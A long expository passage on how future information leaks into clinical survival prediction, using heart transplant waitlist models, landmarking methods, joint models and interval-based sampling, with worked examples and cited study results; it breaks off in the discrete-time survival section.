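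Eugene Blackstone and colleagues at Cleveland Clinic modeled the current hazard of death for heart transplant candidates. They studied 414 patients listed between 2008 and 2013 (Cleveland Clinic, *Continuously Updated Model Promises to Refine Heart Transplant Waitlist Mortality Estimates*), 77 of whom died while waiting (Cardiovascular Business, *Researchers propose dynamic waitlist for heart transplantation*). The model recomputed a patient's risk after each complication or new laboratory result. A neurological event multiplied the hazard by 13.5 (confidence interval 7.63 to 23.8), and a new need for dialysis multiplied it by 3.67.

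Once the model had this information, the patients' characteristics before listing no longer predicted survival. Those characteristics could still be useful on the day of listing, when doctors have nothing newer. Doctors also can't use the ratio of 13.5 to identify which of today's candidates will later have a neurological event. Cleveland Clinic gives no C-index, AUC or prediction horizon for the model. Blackstone proposed using the model to judge how urgently each candidate needs a heart, and the current hazard is a sensible guide for that purpose because doctors make the decision again with every donor.

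### What a score with current values measures

With interval rows, an analyst can calculate a C-index the way the Cox model itself works, by counting how often the patient who died had a higher score on the day of his death than the others still at risk. In the example, he has the marker with a probability of 0.80 and another patient at risk has it with a probability of about 0.057. Counting ties as half,

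C-index = 0.5 + (0.80 − 0.057)/2 = 0.87

The reported accuracy is correct, but it measures only how often, when a patient on the list dies, that day's scores rank him above another patient who is still alive. Because the scores are as recent as the death itself, the prediction horizon is practically zero.

The other shortcut keeps one row per patient and fills it with the last recorded value. For the 100 patients who died, that value comes from the final days of life, when 80 of them have the marker. Of the 900 survivors, 45 have it at the end of the year. The AUC for death within a year is then 0.5 + (0.80 − 0.05)/2 = 0.875. This could be mistaken for the one-year accuracy because all 100 deaths fell within a year of listing.

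On the day of listing, though, only the eight patients who will die within 30 days can be in their crisis. Six or seven of them have the marker, as do 5 per cent of the 92 who will die later in the year. The marker is therefore present in 11.2 per cent of those who will die within the year and 5 per cent of those who will not. The one-year AUC is 0.5 + (0.112 − 0.05)/2, or about 0.53, which is hardly better than guessing.

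The 0.875 is really the marker's accuracy over 30 days. On any day of the year, the marker is present in 80 per cent of the patients who will die within the next 30 days and in 5 per cent of the rest. For a longer horizon of h days, only a share 30/h of the deaths is close enough for the marker to show, and the AUC is 0.5 + 0.375 × 30/h:

| Horizon from the prediction time | AUC of the marker |
|---|---|
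| 30 days | 0.875 |
| 60 days | 0.69 |
| 90 days | 0.625 |
| 180 days | 0.56 |
| 365 days | 0.53 |

The predicted probabilities are also wrong. In the file of last recorded values, 80 of the 125 patients with the marker died, so the risk appears to be 64 per cent. For a patient who has the marker on the day of listing, the risk is 20 per cent.

Because the example spreads deaths evenly over time, it exaggerates the inflation compared with a real heart waiting list. In *State-Level Variation in Waitlist Mortality and Transplant Outcomes*, which covers US candidates from 2011 to 2016, half of those who died on the list did so within 20 days of joining it. With deaths that early, at least half of the patients who die would already be in their last 30 days when they are listed, so the marker's AUC at listing would be 0.69 or more. Using last recorded values would still inflate it to 0.875.

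A horizon can also be too short to be useful. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) warns that when the prediction time is too close to the event, strong predictors reflect an outcome that staff already know about. One of its examples is predicting death as doctors disconnect a ventilator because the family has decided to end treatment. A warning 30 days ahead can be useful, as long as the people using it know that the horizon is 30 days.

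### Leaks in the training data, the test data or both

An analyst can let later values into the training data, the test data, both or neither. We can compare these four cases by adding a second predictor, diabetes, to the example. Half of the patients who die within the year have diabetes, compared with a fifth of the others. Diabetes does not change during the wait and is unrelated to the marker within each group.

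A model trained on last recorded values gives a risk of 53 per cent to a patient who has the marker but not diabetes, and 6 per cent to one who has diabetes but not the marker. A model trained on the values at listing gives them 13 and 21 per cent, so it ranks them the other way round. Testing each model on both kinds of data gives the following accuracy for death within a year:

| Training data | Test data | AUC | Brier score |
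|---|---|---|---|
| last recorded values | last recorded values | 0.91 | 0.046 |
| values at listing | last recorded values | 0.84 | 0.072 |
| last recorded values | values at listing | 0.66 | 0.101 |
| values at listing | values at listing | 0.67 | 0.085 |

Later values in the test data account for nearly all of the difference in AUC. They make a model look far better than it is, even if it was trained without them. If only the training data include later values, the reported score is realistic, but the model is worse than it could have been. In this example, it ranks patients almost as well, but its probabilities are much less accurate. Predicting a 10 per cent risk for every patient would give a Brier score of 0.090, which is better than that of the model trained on last recorded values. Researchers sometimes deliberately remove later values from the test data only, a design known as relaxed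 landmarking.

In *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018) measured three of these four combinations in intensive care records from Boston. For one task, they predicted death in hospital using 49,909 admissions, 5,244 of which ended in death. The leak came from the prediction time, which they set at 24 hours before death or, for survivors, 24 hours before discharge. Nobody can choose that moment in practice, because it depends on how and when the stay will end. Using the last recorded value causes the same leak, since it also counts back from the outcome. Trained and tested this way, their model reached an AUC of 0.963. They point out that a patient about to go home will almost certainly look healthier than one about to die.

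The second task was to predict a low blood potassium result 12 hours ahead. A model trained and tested on moments 12 hours before each potassium test had an AUC of 0.897. When the same model was tested at regular 12-hour intervals from admission, as a hospital would use it, its AUC fell to 0.740. A model trained on the regular intervals reached 0.829 in the same test. The leak therefore inflated the first model's measured AUC by 0.157 and lowered its AUC in use by 0.089 compared with training on regular intervals.

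For deaths, Sherman and colleagues also built models that made a prediction every day. On a realistic test, training that counted back from the end of the stay gave an AUC of 0.831, and training that counted forward from admission gave 0.882. The 0.963 came from a model that made one prediction per patient, so the drop from 0.963 to 0.831 reflects both the switch to daily predictions and the switch to a realistic test. With daily predictions, the leaking test did not inflate the score, because the predictions covered the whole stay, including days when death was still far off. How much a leaking test inflates the score therefore depends on how close the predictions are to the event. They do not report clean training with a leaking test, the combination that gave 0.84 in the example above.

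Their experiments also show that updating has a real benefit. A model trained only on data from the first 12 hours had an AUC of 0.821 when they applied it throughout the stay, compared with 0.882 for the model trained on the whole stay. A higher score for a model with updated values therefore does not prove there is a leak.

### Heart models with a stated horizon

The US candidate risk score ranks adults waiting for a heart transplant by their risk of dying without one. Zhang, Narang and Jasseron (2024), in *Development and validation of a risk score predicting death without transplant*, report its development on 16,905 candidates listed from 2019 to 2022, of whom 796 died without a transplant. The score uses five blood measurements: albumin, bilirubin, sodium, a measure of kidney function, and BNP, a hormone that a strained heart releases. It also uses whether the patient has a long-term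 mechanical heart pump and whether the patient has needed certain kinds of short-term pump support.

The team trained the score at 97 transplant centres and tested it at 41 others, according to HCPLive's *New Risk Score Outperforms Current Model, Could Improve Heart Transplant Allocation*. Testing at separate centres guards against patterns peculiar to one hospital, but not against leakage. The way the prediction is defined protects against leakage. The main AUC is for death within six weeks of listing, and Lyden, White and Parker describe the model as a landmark model with a six-week horizon in *Exploring a New Framework for US Heart Allocation*. The AUC was 0.79 (confidence interval 0.75 to 0.83), against 0.72 for the score used in France and 0.68 for the current six-status system. The C-index was 0.76.

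Fatma, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution*, list one of the inputs as short-term mechanical support "ever used". If "ever" covered the entire wait, this input would leak later history. Zhang and colleagues call the same variable time-varying, which suggests that it counts only the support a patient has had so far and is therefore legitimate. Zhang and Parker (2024) published a correction, *Coding Error in Study of Risk Score Predicting Death Without Transplant*, in the same journal as the study. The figures above are from the original abstract.

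Fatma and colleagues later applied the score to the 4,480 candidates at the original test centres. In statuses 3 and 4, its AUC was 0.82 for candidates without an exception and 0.84 for those with one. In the more urgent statuses 1 and 2, the AUCs were 0.72 and 0.68, respectively. Lower values are expected there because nearly everyone is very ill, so candidates differ less in risk and are harder to rank.

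An allocation score has to rank everyone waiting on a given day, including people who joined the list long ago. Lyden, White and Parker therefore built a second version from all 18,877 adults who were waiting at some point from 2019 to 2022. They tested it on successive six-week periods in 2023, each time following the candidates who were active at the start of the period. To correct for transplants, they gave extra weight to some patients, since sicker candidates are more likely to get a heart and so leave the data before they can die.

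*Risk prediction model for waitlist mortality* (Tibrewala, Pham and colleagues, 2025) also uses a fixed prediction time, three months after the implant of a long-term heart pump. For patients alive on the pump at that point, the model predicts death within two years of the implant, using laboratory values from about that time and complications up to it. The AUC was 0.72 in the American registry used to build the model and 0.62 in a European one.

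### A C-index of 0.94 on the US heart waiting list

*Benchmarking Waitlist Mortality Prediction in Heart Transplantation Through Time-to-Event Modeling* (2025) reports much higher accuracy on the same national waiting-list data, with records up to the end of 2023. Luo, Skandari and colleagues trained a static and a dynamic version of three kinds of survival model. The static version received 43 variables recorded at listing, and the dynamic version received 77, many of which hospitals update during the wait. DeepHit, a neural network that predicts the probability of the event in each future period, performed best.

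| Model | Prediction time | Horizon | AUC | C-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, US score | listing | six weeks | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Tibrewala and colleagues, United States | three months after implant | two years after implant | 0.72 | – |
| Luo and colleagues, static DeepHit | listing | one year | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Luo and colleagues, dynamic DeepHit | not stated | one year | 0.89 | 0.94 |

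The patients do not seem easier to rank than those of the US score. Luo and colleagues rebuilt the French score from its five variables and got a C-index of 0.69 on their data, the same figure that Zhang and colleagues found at their test centres. The increase to 0.94 comes from the new models and their inputs.

Whether the reported accuracy reflects forecasting ability depends on the prediction time, which the paper does not give for the dynamic models. Its formula for DeepHit is a proper forecast: it uses a patient's covariate history up to a time s to give the probability of surviving beyond a later time t. But the paper does not give s for the patients in the test set. It defines time zero as the date of listing and reports a one-year AUC. If each test history stopped at some date and the year ran from that date, the AUC measures a legitimate forecast for people already waiting. If the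 histories ran to the last record and the year ran from listing, the AUC has the same flaw as the 0.875 for the crisis marker. The formula for the Cox model uses the covariates at time t itself, so a C-index calculated directly from it would measure how well the model ranks patients by their hazard at t.

Some details suggest that future information did not leak into the measured accuracy. Luo and colleagues present the model as a tool for updating each patient's risk as new information arrives, and they plot how three patients' predictions changed during their wait. They also report that the average of each updated variable differed little between listing and the last record. The share of patients on a ventilator rose from 2.3 to 3.4 per cent, and mean creatinine rose from 1.49 to 1.50 mg/dL. These averages are weaker evidence than they appear, because only 8 per cent of the patients died,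 so even a sharp decline in their last weeks would barely change an average over all patients.

Other details make the comparison between the static and dynamic models hard to interpret. The paper gives each model's accuracy, its precision (the share of predicted deaths that were real) and its recall (the share of real deaths that it predicted). Together these fix the share of test cases in which the patient died:

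share = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall/precision)

The static DeepHit model's accuracy of 0.80, precision of 0.73 and recall of 0.42 imply that 27 per cent of its test cases had the event. The dynamic version's figures of 0.87, 0.80 and 0.45 imply 20 per cent. The implied share is 27 to 32 per cent for all the models restricted to listing data and 18 to 20 per cent for all three dynamic models. Rounding cannot explain this gap, so the two groups of models were probably not tested on the same cases. This directly affects the Brier score, because a model that gave everyone the average risk would score 0.20 on the static cases and 0.16 on the dynamic ones. Part of the reported improvement in Brier score, from 0.15 to 0.10, would have appeared without any better prediction.

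The dynamic models also use 34 more variables than the static ones, as well as later values, so even a fair test could not show how much of the gain came from the updating.

The selection of patients also used future information, though this affects both versions. Luo and colleagues kept only the 23,807 of 129,616 records that had an updated history. Of these patients, 17,358 received a transplant, 1,898 died and 4,551 left the list for other reasons. Nobody was still waiting when the data ended, which the paper mentions but doesn't explain. When a candidate joins the list, a doctor cannot know that the candidate will have left it by December 2023. For patients who improved, left the list and later rejoined it, the researchers kept only the most recent record, so a later event decided whether the earlier wait counted.

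About 11 per cent of the patients had a first status from the old system, which ended in October 2018, when the updated histories begin. These patients presumably had to survive until then to be included, yet their follow-up starts at listing, so the time between would be immortal time. This may be why a first status of 1A, the most urgent under the old system, looks protective in the Cox model, with a hazard ratio of 0.62. The paper does not identify the reference group, so other explanations are possible.

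Luo and colleagues discuss other limitations. The registry collects data for administration and lacks some relevant clinical features, missing values had to be estimated, and nobody has yet tested the models on another region or health system. Nobody appears to have described the result as leakage in print, and the published details do not establish that it is.

Testing at fixed prediction times would settle the matter, and the registry's own statisticians have already defined suitable groups. *A Dynamic Calculator of Waitlist Outcomes for Adult Heart Transplant Candidates*, by Lyden, Colvin and colleagues, describes separate models for 14,054 candidates at listing, 3,947 still waiting after six months and 2,322 still waiting after a year. The later models use updated values of a few variables, such as urgency status and dialysis. Luo and colleagues' models could be tested at the same three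 times. At each one, the analyst would include everyone still waiting, whether or not they had left the list by the end of 2023, remove any later data from the models' inputs and score the predictions against deaths in the following year. The static and dynamic models would have to be tested on the same candidates.

The result at listing would be the most informative. No covariates have been updated by then, so a dynamic model can beat a static one only through its additional variables. If its AUC stayed near 0.89, that would show that those variables are valuable and that the published figure depends little on later records. If it fell to about 0.77, the dynamic model's advantage would have come from information that arrived during the wait. The tests at six months and one year would then show how much of that advantage remains when the model has to predict future outcomes.

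## How does landmarking keep the future out, and what does it cost?

Landmarking tests a model using only what doctors knew at a chosen moment, called the landmark time. The analyst removes all later information from the model's inputs and makes forecasts only for patients who were still at risk at that time. This allows a fair test of forecasting on completed registry data. It also discards data, and statisticians disagree about how much must be removed from the training patients' records.

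### The procedure

The target is the forecast defined earlier, P(T > s + w | T > s, history up to s), where s is now the landmark time and w the horizon. An analyst with a complete file can estimate it in seven steps:

1. Choose s and the horizon w to suit the decision, for example 100 days after listing and 90 days ahead.
2. Keep only the patients who are still under observation and event-free at s.
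3. Summarize each patient's covariates from records up to s, for example by the last measured value.
4. Restart the clock at s, so that a death on day 185 comes 85 days after a landmark on day 100.
5. Censor everyone who is still event-free at s + w, even if the file shows what happened to them later.
6. Fit an ordinary survival model, treating the summaries as baseline measurements.
7. Test the model on other patients, after applying steps 2 to 5 to their records.

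The patient who died on day 185 had creatinine values of 0.9, 1.5 and 1.2 mg/dL on days 0, 90 and 120. With a horizon of 90 days, he contributes different data at different landmarks:

| Landmark | Creatinine available (mg/dL) | Age of that value | Outcome within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| day 60 | 0.9 | 60 days | alive on day 150 |
| day 100 | 1.5 | 10 days | died after 85 days |
| day 150 | 1.2 | 30 days | died after 35 days |
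| day 200 | – | – | no row, already dead |

The finished file contains all three tests and the date of death, but the row for day 60 contains only the first test and the fact that the patient lived another 90 days.

If the survival model is a Cox model, its hazard after the landmark has the form that *Delayed kernels for longitudinal survival analysis and dynamic prediction* sets out:

λ(t | s) = λ₀(t | s) · exp(β(s) · Z(s)), for s < t ≤ s + w

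The model holds the covariate at Z(s), its value at the landmark, for the whole horizon. A doctor can therefore calculate the forecast survival probability on the landmark day, as exp(−Λ₀ · exp(β(s) · Z(s))), where Λ₀ is the baseline hazard added up from s to s + w.

The censoring in step 5 has the separate purpose of limiting the bias that arises when the covariate's effect on the hazard changes over time, which is more likely over a long period (*Random survival forests for dynamic predictions of a time-to-event outcome*).

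The cut at s must come before any other data preparation, such as filling gaps, and should use the date each value reached the registry.

### From tumour response to forecasting

Landmarking was introduced to deal with immortal time. *A comparison of the beta‐geometric model with landmarking for dynamic prediction* traces it to Anderson, Cain and Gelber, who in 1983 were concerned with studies that compared the survival of cancer patients whose tumours had responded to treatment with that of the others. Such comparisons favour responders, because a patient has to live long enough to respond. Anderson, Cain and Gelber proposed choosing a fixed time after the start of follow-up, keeping only the patients who had survived until then, and grouping them by whether their tumours had responded by that time.

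In the earlier example of a meaningless administrative code, a flag for "ever had the code" gave a C-index of 2/3. At a six-month landmark, 607 of the 1,000 patients are still alive, and 239 of them already have the code. From then on, patients with and without the code die at the same rate, so the code's C-index is 0.5, as it should be. The analysis loses the 393 patients who died before the landmark.

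Hans van Houwelingen adapted the method to forecasting in 2007. He proposed a series of landmark times, so that a doctor could update a patient's forecast as new information came in. *Landmarking 2.0*, which he wrote with Hein Putter, states the principle as "prediction should depend only on the past and nothing but the past".

### Measurements that have gone stale

Few patients have a blood test on the landmark day, so most analysts use the latest earlier value, a method called last observation carried forward. Song, Waitman and colleagues (2020), in *Longitudinal Risk Prediction of Chronic Kidney Disease in Diabetic Patients*, point out that the latest creatinine may be a month old for one patient and a year old for another, and that the model treats the two alike. The model also keeps using that value for the rest of the horizon, while the patient's true creatinine changes. The link between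 the old value and the hazard therefore weakens with time, so the problem is smaller when the horizon is short.

A simple remedy for outdated measurements is to add the time since the measurement as a covariate. A more complex one is to estimate the current value with a mixed model, which fits a trajectory to each patient's measurements and pulls it towards the average trajectory when there are only a few. *Development of a dynamic prediction model*, a study of recurrence after stomach cancer surgery, calls landmarking with the last measured value "landmarking 1.0" and landmarking with the modelled value "landmarking 1.5".

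Fitting the mixed model to complete records can also let later data in. Velasco-Pardo, Lees and colleagues (2026), in *Landmarking with Latent Class Mixed Models for Dynamic Prediction of Time-to-Event Data*, fit their model separately at each landmark, using only the measurements taken so far from patients still at risk. They warn that the fitting may fail at early landmarks, when patients have few measurements, and at late ones, when few patients remain. In that case the analyst can fit one model to all the measurements, but this may bring back the bias because deaths cut some records short.

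### One model for many landmark times

A separate model for every landmark is impractical when doctors may want a forecast at any visit. The usual solution is to build a dataset for each landmark, stack them and fit a single model, known as a landmark supermodel or super-landmark model. The patient in the table above would contribute three rows to the stack. *Individual dynamic prediction and prognostic analysis for long-term allograft survival*, a study of transplanted kidneys with horizons of five and ten years, lets the effect of each covariate change smoothly with the landmark time:

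β(s) = β₀ + β₁s + β₂s²

A similar term, θ(s) = θ₁s + θ₂s², lets the overall hazard differ between landmarks. The model has three coefficients per covariate instead of one at every landmark, and it can make forecasts at times between landmarks.

Landmarks can be years apart or much closer together. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) uses the same kind of stack to predict which hospital patients with a catheter in a large vein will develop a bloodstream infection within the next seven days. One patient can supply several rows with overlapping follow-up, so the standard errors have to account for the dependence between rows.

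Stacking also works with models other than the Cox model. According to *Event history analysis with time-dependent covariates via landmarking supermodels and boosted trees* (2026), it lets a method that works for baseline covariates handle time-varying ones. The paper applies stacking to boosted trees, a machine-learning method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

*A comparative study of methods for dynamic survival analysis* (de Swart, Loog and Krijthe, 2025) introduces random landmarking for neural networks. On each of the network's many passes through the training data, the software picks one visit at random for every patient and hides everything after it. The network therefore trains on records of all lengths without needing a huge stack. Unlike the usual stack, random landmarking does not restrict the training set to patients at risk at a common time.

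### Joint models

Landmarking keeps the covariate fixed after s, whereas a joint model forecasts the covariate as well as survival. One part of the joint model describes how the covariate develops in each patient, for example as a straight line with its own starting level and slope, plus measurement error. The other part is a survival model in which the hazard on any day depends on the line's value that day, without the measurement error. The analyst estimates both parts together. To forecast survival for a new patient, the software generates many possible courses of the covariate that are consistent with his measurements up to s and with his being alive then, calculates the survival probability for each and averages the results.

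*Dynamic Predictions with Time-Dependent Covariates in Survival Analysis* illustrates the difference with a patient who was last measured in year 3 and needs a forecast in year 5. Landmarking with the last value uses the result from year 3. The joint model projects her values to year 5, using data from other patients who had similar results in the first three years and were measured again later. Training on those later measurements is legitimate because the model uses them to learn how the covariate tends to change, but a test patient's record still has to stop at s.

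The paper also compares what each method assumes:

| | Landmarking | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of visits | unrelated to the covariate and to survival | may depend on earlier results |
| Missing values | missing purely by chance | may depend on recorded results |
| Censoring | unrelated to earlier results | may depend on earlier results |
| Course of the covariate | no model needed | needs a roughly correct model |
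| Several covariates | one more column for each | one more model for each |

The first row matters in practice because doctors ask patients to come back sooner when their results get worse. The joint model accounts for this if its description of how the covariate changes over time is roughly correct.

The paper tested both methods on 285 patients who had received a human tissue valve in the aorta, the main artery from the heart. The models had to predict which of the 207 patients still at risk after 7.5 years would die or need another operation within two years. Using the current value of measured blood flow through the valve, the joint model had an AUC of 0.61 and the landmark model 0.56. The paper appears to have fitted and tested the models on the same patients, which would favour the more flexible joint model. It then simulated 200 datasets and tested on patients left out of the fitting.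 Joint models gave more accurate probabilities in three of four scenarios and about the same in the fourth. But the simulated data were generated from joint models, so the results show how well joint models work when their assumptions hold. *Landmarking 2.0* cites other simulations in which joint models could do worse than landmarking when they got the covariate's average course wrong.

Joint models also become very slow to fit with more than a few time-varying covariates, and a registry may hold dozens. Newer software reduces the computing time. *FastJM* (2026) demonstrates a model with three biomarkers and has an option that combines joint modelling with landmarking, leaving out patients who had the event before the landmark and modelling survival from that point.

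*Landmarking 2.0* proposes a method between the two. The analyst first fits a simple model of the biomarker's average course and of how strongly a patient's values at different times are correlated. For each patient at risk at s, this model uses his measurements up to s to predict his value on every later day, assuming he is still alive then. A Cox model then uses these predictions as a time-varying covariate. They change from day to day after the landmark, but the doctor can calculate them all at s, so no later measurement of the patient enters the forecast.

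Putter and van Houwelingen tried this on 488 patients with liver cirrhosis from a trial in Copenhagen in the 1960s. The biomarker was the prothrombin index, a measure of blood clotting that reflects how well the liver works. To predict a patient's survival from year 3 to year 5, they fitted the models without that patient's data.

| Method | Brier score | Improvement on a model without covariates |
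|---|---|---|
| No covariates | 0.168 | – |
| Joint model | 0.165 | 2.1% |
| Last value carried forward | 0.159 | 5.8% |
| Modelled value at s | 0.155 | 8.0% |
| Expected values after s | 0.155 | 8.0% |
| Expected values after s, "revival" version | 0.154 | 8.7% |

Modelling the value at the landmark helped, but forecasting it beyond the landmark added almost nothing. The revival version models the biomarker's course backwards from the day of death. Its small lead may be partly due to an extra step that recalibrated its probabilities before scoring. Putter and van Houwelingen also warn that the prothrombin index falls steeply only in the last two months of life, which makes the fall hard to foresee over two years. The crisis marker in the waiting-list example has the same weakness. The differences are modest and come from a single dataset, and Putter and van Houwelingen do not claim their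 method is always best.

### Strict and relaxed landmarking

The four combinations of clean and leaking data showed why the test data must stop at the landmark, s. Researchers disagree on whether the training data must stop there too. Strict landmarking cuts them at s, while relaxed landmarking trains on complete records.

Gomon, Putter and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic prediction of survival using multivariate functional principal component analysis*, named the two designs and compared them. Their method summarizes each patient's measurements as an average curve plus a few standard patterns, and a Cox model uses the amount of each pattern as a covariate. They see two faults in relaxed landmarking. It trains on patients who had the event before the landmark time s, whose measurements probably followed a different course, and it summarizes complete records although only measurements up to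 s are available when the forecast is made.

They simulated 1,600 patients with three covariates, measured every three months for up to 15 years. Average survival was about 7.5 years, and the landmarks were at 3, 6 and 9 years. Because they had generated the data, they knew each patient's true survival probability and could measure how far each prediction was from it.

Strict landmarking with a correctly specified model came closest to the true probabilities overall. Its advantage was largest at late landmarks, even though it had the fewest training patients there. At 3 and 6 years, the relaxed method was slightly better over short horizons when the covariates depended on age. Most patients are still alive at early landmarks, so the two methods train on nearly the same people.

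The AUC and the Brier score did not show this pattern. At late times, when few patients were left, some badly specified models even scored better on these measures than the true probabilities did. Gomon and colleagues call this alarming, because researchers with real patients can observe only the outcomes, not the true probabilities.

A Brier score can favour the wrong prediction by chance. Suppose that 100 patients each have a true risk of 30 per cent, and a model predicts 35 per cent for all of them. The true risk has the better expected Brier score, 0.2100 against 0.2125 for the model. But if 33 or more patients die, which happens almost three times in ten, the model gets the better score. Comparing AUCs would not reveal the error, because both predictions rank the patients in the same way.

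Gomon and colleagues then used 21 time-varying covariates to predict dementia in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running study of healthy people and people with memory problems. Their text gives the number of participants as 1,643, but their table gives 1,625. Strict landmarking had a better AUC and Brier score at all four landmarks, from 3.5 to 5 years. These two measures had not shown the differences in the simulation, so the result supports strict landmarking but provides less information about the accuracy of the probabilities. Before 3.5 years, there were too few measurements to fit the strict model with all the covariates.

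De Swart and colleagues compared four training designs: "none" (their name for relaxed landmarking), strict, super and random. They used four simulated scenarios, each with 1,000 training patients and 3,000 test patients, and repeated the training ten times. They compared the designs mainly in the scenario where the covariates changed at a different speed in each patient. In that scenario, training without landmarking generally gave the worst results. Strict and super landmarking usually performed similarly, with strict ahead for most of the Cox models.

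A recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's visits in order, was the most sensitive to the choice of landmarking in training. When trained to predict survival from complete records, it had a very high error on the shortened test records, probably because it had learned to rely on the values just before the event, which are missing when a real forecast is made. A version trained only to predict the next measurements gave decent results without landmarking, because it had to learn how the covariates change. With any form of landmarking in training, the survival-trained network did better than that version.

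Their results on ADNI differed from those of Gomon and colleagues. Among 1,390 participants, super and random landmarking often performed better than both strict landmarking and no landmarking. A super-landmark model that used only the last visit and a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees, had the highest average AUC, 0.96, with a Brier score of 0.07. The high AUC is not surprising, because the inputs included scores on cognitive tests that doctors also use to diagnose dementia.

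De Swart and colleagues attribute the poor results of strict landmarking to the shrinking risk set:

| Landmark | Participants still at risk | Share of the original 1,390 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,161 | 84% |
| 2 years | 842 | 61% |
| 3 years | 583 | 42% |
| 4 years | 301 | 22% |

Dementia can account for at most about 240 of the 1,089 people missing by year 4, since 83 per cent of participants were never diagnosed with it during follow-up. For most of the others, follow-up had ended, often because they had joined the study late. Stacking the four landmarks gives 2,887 rows for a single model, compared with 301 from the last landmark alone.

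The choice of model probably also contributed to the disagreement. The Cox models of de Swart and colleagues had many covariates and no penalty on the coefficients, and some may have failed to converge on the smaller samples. The best strict model of Gomon and colleagues did have a penalty. The random survival forest lost little accuracy at late landmarks and did about equally well under all four designs. The evidence favours strict landmarking when there are many patients at every landmark, but a stack is safer when there are few, since the covariates in each row still stop at that row's landmark.

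### A registry and a set of family practices

Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease that affects around 10,000 people in the United Kingdom. Doctors usually diagnose it in the first months of life, so a forecast based on the first record would ignore decades of later measurements. *Dynamic Prediction of Survival in Cystic Fibrosis* (Keogh, Seaman and colleagues, 2018) applied landmarking to the UK patient registry to predict survival from up-to-date information. *Results from an online survey of adults with cystic fibrosis* describes a model from the same registry that makes personalized predictions using clinical data collected over the years. The survey was the first to ask people with the disease whether they want such a prediction and how they would like to see it.

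Paige, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *Landmark Models for Optimizing the Use of Repeated Measurements of Risk Factors*, used the records of ten family practices in England and Wales to predict heart disease and stroke over the next ten years. They set landmarks at five-year intervals from age 40 to 85. At each landmark age, they included people who were registered with a practice and had no earlier diagnosis of cardiovascular disease or prescription for statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs). A mixed model estimated each person's current blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking status from past records. They then stacked the landmark datasets and fitted a Cox model, which they tested by leaving out one practice at a time.

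Among 32,328 people, the model with repeated measurements had a C-index of 0.768 (confidence interval 0.759 to 0.777). A basic model with only sex, age, diabetes and treatment for high blood pressure reached 0.752, so the repeated measurements added 0.016. Much of the C-index comes from comparing younger people with older ones, and it was lower among people of the same age. The Brier score was 0.041 for both models.

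Paige and colleagues did use later information to select patients when they left out people who had no measurement of any risk factor between entering and leaving the study. Someone first measured at 60 could therefore qualify, while someone who died at 55 without a measurement could not. If people also counted at landmarks before their first measurement, the analysis would include some immortal time. The effect is probably small and would apply to both models, so it should matter little when comparing them.

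### Fewer patients, arbitrary times and lost history

Losing patients at late landmarks is the most serious drawback in small registries. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because a patient who died in year 1 never needed a forecast in year 3. De Swart and colleagues argue, however, that such a patient's early measurements may still be informative, since people join an observational study at different stages of a disease, and one person's first year may resemble another's third. A stack keeps this patient in the rows for the landmarks he reached. Gomon and colleagues suggest a compromise they call truncated relaxed landmarking, in which a model for a landmark at 2 years might train on the first 3.5 years of each record. This gives the model more measurements but lets some data from after the landmark back into training.

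The choice of landmark times can also seem arbitrary, and a researcher who tries several could report only the one with the best results. Clinical decisions often provide a natural time, such as a yearly check-up. *Predicting the risk of a clinical event using longitudinal data* makes every clinic visit a landmark, since that is when a doctor would want a forecast. Song and colleagues set landmarks at each full year after the onset of diabetes and predicted kidney disease in the following year among 14,039 patients. Their model, which carries over what it learned at earlier landmarks, had AUCs of 0.83, 0.78 and 0.82 in years 2, 3 and 4, and outperformed a model using only the latest values. It is still unclear whether unevenly spaced landmarks, or landmarks that depend on the data, would make better use of a registry.

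Using only the last value discards the rest of the history, including whether a patient is getting better or worse. An analyst can add the slope between the last two measurements, a running average or a modelled value, all calculated from data up to s. Velasco-Pardo and colleagues add a label for the type of course a patient seems to be following. *Retarded kernels for longitudinal survival analysis and dynamic prediction* fits one model to all the available data instead of separate landmark models, giving older measurements less weight. On three clinical datasets, this model predicted about as accurately as landmarking and joint models.

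The extra history often adds little accuracy. In the family-practice records, the last value, the average of past values and the modelled value gave similar accuracy. On ADNI, no method that used the whole history did better than using the last visit alone. But in the cirrhosis trial, replacing the last value with a modelled one raised the improvement in the Brier score from 5.8 to 8.0 per cent. The benefit presumably depends on how noisy and how old the measurements are.

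### Forecasts for survivors only

A model with its landmark at one year applies only to patients who reach one year. It gives no information about a newly listed patient's first year, which requires a model with its landmark at listing. This is hardly a defect for forecasting, since nobody needs a forecast made at one year for a patient who died in month 3.

Ignoring changes after the landmark becomes a problem when researchers read the coefficients as effects of a treatment or event. Suppose the administrative code in the waiting-list example is replaced by a complication that doubles the death rate from 1 to 2 per year. At a landmark of six months, patients who already have the complication face a 63 per cent risk of dying in the next six months. Those without it face a 45 per cent risk, because some will develop it during that time. If none could, their risk would be 39 per cent. For a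 doctor, 45 per cent is the right forecast. But the average hazards of the two groups differ by a factor of 1.7 rather than 2, so the landmark comparison underestimates the effect of the complication.

*Estimating Treatment Effects in Complex Disease Dynamics* (2026) finds the same distortion in simulations of donor stem cell transplants. Patients who receive a transplant after the landmark still count as untreated. If the transplant helps, they improve the untreated group's outcomes, which biases the landmark estimates against transplant. The paper notes that landmark supermodels were designed for prediction among people who have survived to s, and that their results need not match a treatment effect measured from the start of follow-up.

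## How does interval-based sampling work, and when does the sampling itself leak?

A landmark model forecasts from one chosen day and leaves out everyone who had the event before then. Interval-based sampling divides each patient's follow-up into short periods, with a separate forecast for each, so a patient who dies in the second month still contributes two months of data. The method is sound if the data for each period include only what doctors knew when it began, and if the analyst chooses the periods without using the outcome.

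### Follow-up as a series of short forecasts

In a discrete-time survival model, the hazard is a probability rather than a rate. For patient i and interval j it is

hᵢⱼ = P(event in interval j | event-free at its start, covariates known then)

To survive several intervals, a patient has to get through each of them, so the probability of still being event-free after interval j is a product:

S(j) = (1 − h₁) · (1 − h₂) · … · (1 − hⱼ)

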